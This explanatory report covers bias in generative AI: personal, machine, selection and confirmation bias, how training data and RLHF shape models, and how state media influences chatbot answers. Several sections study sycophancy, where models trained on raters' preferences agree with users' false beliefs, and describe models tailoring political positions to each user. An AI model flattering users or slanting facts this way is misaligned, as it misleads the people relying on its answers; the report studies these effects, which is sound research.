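# Personal, machine, selection and confirmation bias in AI-generated content, and the role of training data

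## Four types of bias and the path from source text to AI answer

Generative AI systems produce text, images and sound by reproducing patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Most people encounter them as large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bias in these models' answers comes from the people who wrote the material, the choice of material, the training, and sometimes the person asking the question. University libraries, many of which now teach students how to judge AI answers, often sort bias by these causes.

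The University of Illinois Library's *Introduction to Generative AI*, a guide last updated in August 2025, lists four types of bias. Personal bias comes from "data inputters", meaning anyone who provides data or content. Machine bias comes from the origin of the data. Selection bias comes from the exclusion of underrepresented or marginalized communities. Confirmation bias comes from users, who may rephrase a prompt until they get the answer they most want.

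Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot where to eat in an unfamiliar city. If most of the city's restaurant reviewers disliked spicy food, the chatbot may advise against a very good curry house, which is personal bias. If much of the text about the city came from hotel and booking sites, the answer may read like a brochure, which is machine bias. Districts whose residents rarely post reviews may not appear at all, which is selection bias. Confirmation bias comes from the traveller rather than the data when they have already settled on one restaurant and keep rewording the question until the chatbot recommends it.

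These labels are not standard, and readers who move between guides can easily misread them. "Machine bias" causes the most confusion. *Algorithmic/Machine-Learning Bias*, part of a State University of New York guide, uses it as another name for machine-learning bias and includes the faults that appear when someone applies an algorithm to new data or a new setting. TechTarget's *What is machine learning bias (AI bias)?* traces the problem to "erroneous assumptions" in the learning process. Many people know the phrase from journalism. Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that ProPublica published an investigation called "Machine bias" in 2016 about software that US courts used to predict reoffending.

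"Confirmation bias" also has more than one meaning. Chapman University's *Bias in AI* uses the term for an AI system that relies too heavily on patterns already in its data, such as a hiring algorithm that favours men because most past successful candidates were men. UC Irvine Libraries' *Generative AI and Information Literacy* applies it to the person reading the information, and the University of Regina Library classes it as a bias in the human operator. The meaning of "personal bias" varies as well. Stanford University Libraries' *Understanding and Using AI Workflows with FOLIO* (2024), a workshop for library staff, uses it for bias that programmers introduce.

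Other institutions don't use these four labels. The University of Edinburgh lists seven types, including historical bias, cultural bias and "data drift". *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses three broad categories: systemic, statistical and human. Confirmation bias falls under human bias.

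The rest of this report uses the four terms as follows. Personal bias is bias from the views and habits of the people who write, label or rate the data. Machine bias is bias from the origin of the data and from what training and text generation do to it, which is somewhat wider than the Illinois definition. Selection bias is the over- or under-representation of groups, languages or topics in the data. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. This last definition covers AI systems as well as people, because a system that runs searches on a user's behalf can also do this.

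### Two senses of "bias"

Library guides use the word "bias" in two senses. One is a departure from some reference, as in the UC Davis Library's definition of bias as systematic error in an algorithm's outputs or processes. The other is unfair treatment of a group, as in the University of Edinburgh's definition of biases as stereotypes, prejudices or favouritism against people with certain characteristics.

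Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat the first sense of bias, deviation from a standard, as basic. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. A self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may match Pittsburgh traffic perfectly and still be biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole. For a language model, the standard might be the population, the facts, or a balanced set of views, so a claim of bias means little until someone names the standard. Not every deviation is a fault. Autocorrect leans towards common words and standard spellings, as an article in the legal journal *Judicature* points out, and people rely on it for that reason.

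A system can be unbiased by a statistical standard but biased by a moral one, or the reverse. When Danks and London wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States. A model that gave 7.8% of its fictional aerospace engineers female names would match that figure exactly, but a critic could still object that it was passing on an injustice. Danks and London describe the reverse case, in which developers make a healthcare system statistically biased by deliberately skewing its training data, so that it does not perpetuate an unfair status quo.

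An experiment on storytelling shows the same split in real models. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models from 2024 and early 2025 to begin a story about a character with a given job. They covered 106 occupations, collected 75 stories per occupation from each model, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. Depending on the model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics, so by that reference the models were biased towards female characters.

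But Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most male to most female. In all ten models, the ranking was closer to people's stereotypes about jobs than to the actual workforce. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, had found a similar tendency towards stereotype in four models from early 2023, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. So a developer who reduced the number of women in the stories to match the totals in the labour statistics would remove one bias but could leave the stereotyped ranking unchanged.

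Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the later stages of training, in which developers turn a raw model into a polite assistant. GPT-2 XL, an older model that skipped those stages, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. This comparison is suggestive at best, since GPT-2 XL also differs from its successors in size and data, but it is a reason to examine each stage separately.

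### How a text reaches the model

Personal bias enters at the start of the path, when a person writes the source text. That text becomes training data only if developers include it in their collection. According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), developers of openly documented models draw mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, and add more carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia and books.

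Companies with closed models disclose less, but the outline is similar. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists data from Common Crawl and the company's own web crawler, licensed and other private datasets, physical texts, chats from users who allow it, and synthetic data (material generated by other AI models). The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This mix of sources introduces machine bias. It also introduces selection bias, because people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the available material.

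Developers then filter the text, removing duplicates, page elements such as menus, adult content, and text that an automatic classifier scores as toxic. Jurafsky and Martin warn that these classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English, so filtering meant to reduce prejudice can also remove text by the people it was supposed to protect. Filtering and mixing change the collection considerably. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually open model, describes a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens drawn from an already cleaned pool of 9 trillion.

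### Why a model repeats the frequencies of its corpus

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across this whole body of text, called the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates new probabilities for the next word.

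The probabilities come from the corpus, and a small invented case shows how. Say the corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The professor said that", and the next word is "he" in 80 of them and "she" in 20. At each word, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that really came next, and computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. If the model gives "he" the probability *p* and "she" the rest, its average penalty over the 100 sentences is

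−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*).

An even-handed prediction, *p* = 0.5, gives a penalty of 0.69, and an exaggerated one, *p* = 0.95, gives 0.64. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when *p* = 0.8, which is the share in the corpus. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce the penalty, so it pushes the prediction towards 0.8 whatever the real proportion of men among professors. The procedure never compares the prediction with a list of university staff.

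Real models do not keep a separate tally for each phrase, so sentences about judges or surgeons can also change the prediction for professors. The way software chooses a word matters too. Software that draws at random from the probabilities will write "he" about 80 times in 100, while software that always takes the most probable word will write "he" every time. The second method makes the output more one-sided than the corpus, which is one way machine bias can go beyond the bias in the source text.

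### Post-training

After pre-training alone, a model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers fix this in post-training. They first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Then they have human raters or another model choose between two answers to the same prompt. They often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and adjust the language model until it produces answers that score well. A further step rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics.

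Personal bias enters a second time at this stage, through the tastes of the people who write the examples and choose between answers. Raters who like agreement, for instance, can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training 45 billion, less than 1% as much. Post-training can still have a large influence, because it is when developers decide how the model will address people and what it will decline to do. If Chen and colleagues are right, it was enough to replace a surplus of men in the stories they studied with a surplus of women.

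### Prompts, retrieval and the finished answer

After training, the model answers a user's question by continuing the text that begins with it, so the question's wording shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Confirmation bias usually enters at this point, because a question that assumes its answer makes some continuations more likely than others.

Many systems now search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) give three reasons for it: models generate false facts, their training data lacks private material such as medical records or company files, and it doesn't cover events after training. First, a retriever, the part of a search system that scores and ranks documents against a query, selects the few that match best. Then the language model writes an answer with those documents added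 to its prompt. Some retrievers count shared words. Others convert the query and each document into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are, so they can match a question about cars to a page that only mentions automobiles.

An AI agent, a model that can operate other programs, runs the search itself. It writes a query, reads the results, and may write another query based on them, so its first guess can influence what it reads next.

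Retrieval gives the model newer and more specific material, but it also gives each type of bias another way to enter the answer. The retrieved pages can reflect their authors' views. The retriever's index leaves out some pages. The wording of the query may favour one answer. The ranking can favour some pages for reasons unrelated to quality. One example is source bias, a tendency to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning.

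The University of Illinois Library adds a fifth term, automation bias, for when people grow so comfortable with these tools and trust them so much that they depend on them for answers and decisions. These readers are less likely to notice bias in the text. Some of the unchecked text then goes back onto the web, where crawlers collect it to train the next model. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, call the likely result feedback bias. In their example, a model learns geography partly from earlier models' answers and so magnifies both the fabrications and the English-speaking view of the world in those answers.

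### Three defects in the sources

Three defects in data quality matter most for bias, illustrated here with examples from the University of Edinburgh's guidance. Discriminatory sources demean or stereotype a group, or record decisions that treated it unfairly. For example, AI systems have suggested lower starting salaries for women, in line with the existing pay gap. Outdated sources contain facts or attitudes that have since changed. A model whose data ended before 2020 would give career advice that did not account for the pandemic or the remote work that followed. Narrow sources cover too few groups, languages or points of view. This is probably why many AI tools lean towards the cultural norms of English-speaking and European countries.

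Fact-checking alone will not find all of these. Every sentence in a narrow collection may be true, and an old salary table may be an accurate record of unfair pay. Waters and Honenberger discuss a loan-approval algorithm whose developers used US repayment records from 1931 to 2023, a period that includes decades of discrimination against borrowers who were not white or not male. They argue that such data is acceptable as a description of the past but becomes a problem when a bank uses it to predict who will repay a loan next year.

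## Personal bias: the views of the people who write and rate text

A language model takes in the views of three groups of people. Authors write the text it learns from, paid raters judge its draft answers, and developers write the rules for both the raters and the model. Much of the recent evidence concerns politics, where people's views differ openly and researchers can compare a model's answers with known positions.

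### Authors of the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the text models learn from leans left. They studied Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose developers publish their training data and whose collections barely overlap. They drew a random sample of at least 170,000 English documents from each pre-training collection, excluding code and mathematics, and also examined two post-training sets for Olmo 3. Two language models classified every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two broke ties. "Neutral" covered both centrist text and text with no political content.

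| Collection | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
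| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents took a political side. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents averaged about 3.2 across the four pre-training collections and two post-training sets, but about 2.1 across the pre-training collections alone.

When tested on news articles that people had already labelled, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. In three collections, Ceron and colleagues could also count texts by the known leanings of news outlets, and they found an imbalance in the same direction in all three. Whether the imbalance is a bias depends on the standard used. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stances" and do not argue that the two sides should have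 equal space.

They then compared the documents with the models' own positions. They took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week, and gave the models 72 versions of each statement, 30 times per version. Another language model labelled the documents' positions on the same eight policy issues, which included migration, welfare and the environment. The models' positions mostly matched those in their training documents, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already about 0.9 before post-training. The exception was Pythia, which often gave invalid answers. Its correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

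A correlation this strong is still weak evidence of causation. Each figure is based on only eight policy issues, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon 2, the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98. The four pre-training collections are also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match even a collection it was not trained on. Language models did the labelling, so any political leaning in those models could affect the measurements. A proper test would be to change the training documents, retrain the model and check whether its positions change.

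Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, made this kind of comparison for stereotypes, but not for political positions, using 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text. One of their two tests, StereoSet, pairs a stereotyped sentence with its opposite and records how often the model favours the stereotype, so 50% means no preference. Models whose training text left out Reddit, the discussion site, had gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but their race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. A model trained on a three-to-one blend of two collections scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either collection alone (61.9% and 61.0%).

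The choice of authors therefore changes the model, but a developer can't easily predict how. Some of these differences may also be due to chance. When researchers trained a smaller model ten times, changing only the random starting point, its StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points.

Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training. In one Olmo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pre-training, and post-training changed it only slightly. This fits the storytelling experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which post-training probably raised the number of women in the stories but did not change the stereotyped order of the occupations.

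### How raters' choices become a model's habits

Developers turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into the reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes as a common basis for reward models. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

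Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the language model can either agree or correct the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the formula gives that reply a score higher than the correcting reply's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

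When developers then train the language model to score well, they add a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty, and a small beta lets the model move further. The ideal balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/beta) / Z,

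where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gave each of the two replies half the time, and beta is 0.1. The difference in reward multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the model now agrees about 98% of the time. With beta at 1, it would agree 60% of the time, exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. The weak penalty has turned a mild preference among raters into near-constant agreement. Even if the original model had agreed only 10% of the time, it would now agree about 86% of the time.

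Actual training only approximates this ideal solution, but models pick up and strengthen what raters like. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on training models with people's preferences, longer replies tended to get higher ratings, and the trained models' first replies were on average 71 characters longer than the untrained versions'. Over a whole conversation the difference grew to 297 characters.

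### When training amplifies agreement

The two-reply example leaves open when a real model, with countless possible answers, will drift towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition. Take all the answers that the original model might give to a prompt containing a false belief. Score each one 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. At the ideal solution, the change in how often the model agrees is

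Cov(agreement, exp(reward/beta)) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have the larger values of exp(reward/beta). Sycophancy therefore grows if agreement is over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly, and shrinks if it is under-represented. In the two-reply example, the formula gives a rise of 48 percentage points, from 50% to 98%. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter beta for the inverse of the quantity here, so their formulas look slightly different.)

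When training pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough to raise it, even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. If the model initially corrects a certain mistake almost every time, there are few agreeing answers to reinforce, so the change is small unless the pressure is very strong.

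The average reward depends in turn on both how often each kind of answer wins and how strongly raters prefer it. For example, ten pairs of answers might each contain one that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% choose it. Each of the nine adds 0.405 to agreement's total, but the tenth subtracts about 4.6, so the reward favours correction overall, even though a survey that counted only wins would favour agreement.

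Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

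Why raters reward agreement is less certain. They may find a supportive answer kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the two-reply example, it is 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and returns the probability of the agreeing reply to 50%. Of all the ways to prevent that increase in sycophancy, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least, so the model should keep most of what it learned from the raters about other matters.

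The correction requires software that can recognise when an answer agrees with a user's belief. This is difficult when the user only hints at the belief or the answer endorses it through a slanted choice of facts. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but did not train a model with the correction. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

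### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that a rater has a settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored the harmfulness of two prompts about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, about 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

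These errors did not cancel out, as random errors mostly would in a large dataset. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may be an effect of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

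Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the strain of the work is one reason a rater's judgments might change. They suggest that people who read distressing material for long hours may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift. With beta at 0.1, the formula above implies that a model that had given the comforting answer half the time would now give it about 77% of the time.

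Shared conditions also reduce the independent information a large workforce provides. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test the idea on raters but report no results.

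### Does it matter who the raters are?

The first large studies of models' opinions, in 2023, gave models multiple-choice questions from public opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of different groups of Americans. The models often refused to answer, and small changes in wording could alter their choices. Elle avoided both problems by examining seven reward models directly, because a reward model scores every possible answer. The reward models varied a lot in how well they matched the public overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly stable. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, though this does not show that raters from those groups caused the match.

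In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how raters' backgrounds affect language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's, and copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives'. The raters' backgrounds thus had a modest influence. The experiment measured tone and toxicity, so it doesn't show how much raters shift a model's political opinions.

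The way the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority verdict cut it by 16. The extra examples that come from using every rating are probably not the main reason, because training on a single average rating for each answer worked almost as well (23 points). Majority voting discards the information that a minority of raters found an answer offensive.

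### When a rater's judgment is expertise

A rater's influence on a model is not always a bias. If a pharmacist prefers the answer with the correct dose of a medicine, the model should learn that preference. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can apply the developers' preferences to new cases, supply evidence about some question, or decide a matter on behalf of the public. Raters with relevant knowledge should count for more on factual questions, while a panel judging a community's standards, such as whether an expression is offensive, should resemble that community.

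Coyne adds that people in a particular social position can sometimes foresee harms that outsiders miss. This may explain why women gave higher toxicity ratings in the study by Ali and colleagues. All the prompts concerned gender, so the women's ratings could reflect experience of such insults rather than a lower tolerance for rude language. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

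The argument from expertise does not support a rater who rewards agreement with a factual mistake, and it is hard to apply to one who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another. Developers also still have to decide which raters count as experts and on what subjects.

### Developers and their guidelines

Some developers have been open about using raters to spread their own judgments. Coyne points to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A panel chosen this way will look more unanimous than the public is. That same year, researchers at Anthropic instead mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful"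 and "harmless" meant.

Developers can also replace most of the raters with a language model that compares answers by applying a list of written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. This removes the effect of individual raters' moods and inconsistencies, but Coyne argues that the principles are specific enough to reflect some of the designers' preferences. In a variation, a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles instead.

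The choice of starting model can also bias a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one rated "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. So a reward model can be biased even if its developer recruits a perfectly balanced panel of raters.

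Differences between developers also appear in finished products. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models from several regions to describe well-known political figures. The moral judgments in the descriptions varied with the developer's region and the language of the question. They also varied among American models, particularly on progressive values. This comparison can't prove the claim in the title, since developers in different countries may also use different training text, some of it from state-controlled media.

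Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives stronger evidence that company policy matters. In 7,500 scripted conversations, users who were identical except for their randomly assigned politics asked six companies' models about several topics. Every model went along with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, but their responses on abortion varied widely. OpenAI's GPT sided with whichever user it was talking to, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, though without adopting their views. xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

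Since all six could adapt to the user on pizza, Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion reflects a policy rather than an inability. OpenAI publishes some of its policies in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes some of its own in a "constitution". But companies disclose only part of the process, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a given behaviour comes from the written rules, the raters, hidden instructions added to each conversation, or a filter. The behaviour can also change without notice. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion as well, but Grok 4.3 no longer did.

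The AI developer xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies with Wikipedia's, estimating for each sentence whether the author seems to support conservatives or liberals. By this measure, 89% of the 572 Republican politicians' biographies were further to the right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The 590 Democratic politicians' biographies differed little on average, as did the full set of 98,013 biographies, most of which have nothing to do with American politics. The comparison measures the distance between the two encyclopedias and doesn't show which is closer to neutral.

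## Machine bias: where the data comes from and what training does to it

Some institutions publish far more text than any individual author, and they put it where crawlers can easily collect it. State-owned news sites are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and some have sued AI companies for using their articles. A developer who gathers text from the open web will therefore collect a lot of official text, whatever the developer's politics. Training and text generation can then increase the imbalance.

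The most detailed evidence concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper that combines six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow government-written news from the web into chatbots' answers. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of this "state-coordinated media".

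### Official text in a public training corpus

The researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training collection of about 189 million Chinese-language documents derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using a similarity score that runs from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. This threshold allows for the advertisements and other extra text on web pages, and human readers generally suspected copying in the pairs that met it.

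About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

A widely repeated figure from this study is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because the 1.64% for state-coordinated text includes pages anywhere on the web that share enough wording with a state article, while the 0.0402% for Wikipedia includes only pages on Wikipedia's own domain, not copies on other sites. When Waight and colleagues matched Wikipedia by wording too, using a collection of similar size, the ratio fell to 12. Counting both by domain happens to give 41 again, because Chinese government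 and court websites supply 1.65% of the documents, but not everything on those sites is news or propaganda.

### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, gave five models the first half of each, and compared the models' endings with the real ones. They counted an ending as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the real one was less than 40% of its length.

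The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so ease of guessing does not explain the result. The completions are good evidence that the models saw such text in training, but a model can memorise a slogan without its other output reflecting the view behind it.

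The researchers later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer and larger models memorised more, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within a single model avoids this problem, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

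### Changing the training data

Testing whether state media changes a model's answers requires changing the training data and comparing the results. Waight and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics in the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same training in following English instructions. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

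After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents also shifted the answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. So some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted news added to it. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered "China is a democratic country", while one trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still described China as autocratic.

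Of the six studies, only this one directly tests whether state media in the training data causes more favourable answers, and it finds that it does for this model. The effect could be much smaller in commercial models. The state articles came at the end of training, and models tend to retain recent examples better than early ones. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues replicated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

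### The same question in Chinese and English

The added articles had their strongest effect when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. They had some effect in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less in Korean. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour the Chinese government more when asked in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in each language. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model is not just more positive in Chinese on every topic. When language models were the judges, the figure for China was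 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Another study found the same tendency with questions that real users asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In its Chinese-language sample, half of the political requests to ChatGPT were for help with writing, such as school essays and work documents. A slant in these answers can end up in text that appears under a person's name.

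Because the researchers controlled the language of the prompt, these audits show that the language causes the difference, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese without government involvement may also be kinder to China than people who write in English. The Llama experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect there than ordinary Chinese text.

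Governments can also influence models by means other than training data. DeepSeek-R1, developed by a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts.

### Thirty-seven countries

The last of the six studies, by Waight and colleagues, compares 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its government's media rules would affect most of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models a set of about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its own language favoured its leaders and institutions. In the freest countries, there was little difference between the two languages, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical.

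This result is a correlation. Countries with less press freedom also tend to differ in wealth and in how much text their people put online, and these differences could contribute to the pattern. The researchers did rule out the possibility that these languages produce more favorable answers about governments in general, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages.

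Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the pattern held in newer models. The re-run used different judges and left out questions that a model refused to answer, according to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion website. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, so its results cover a much narrower set than those of GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%.

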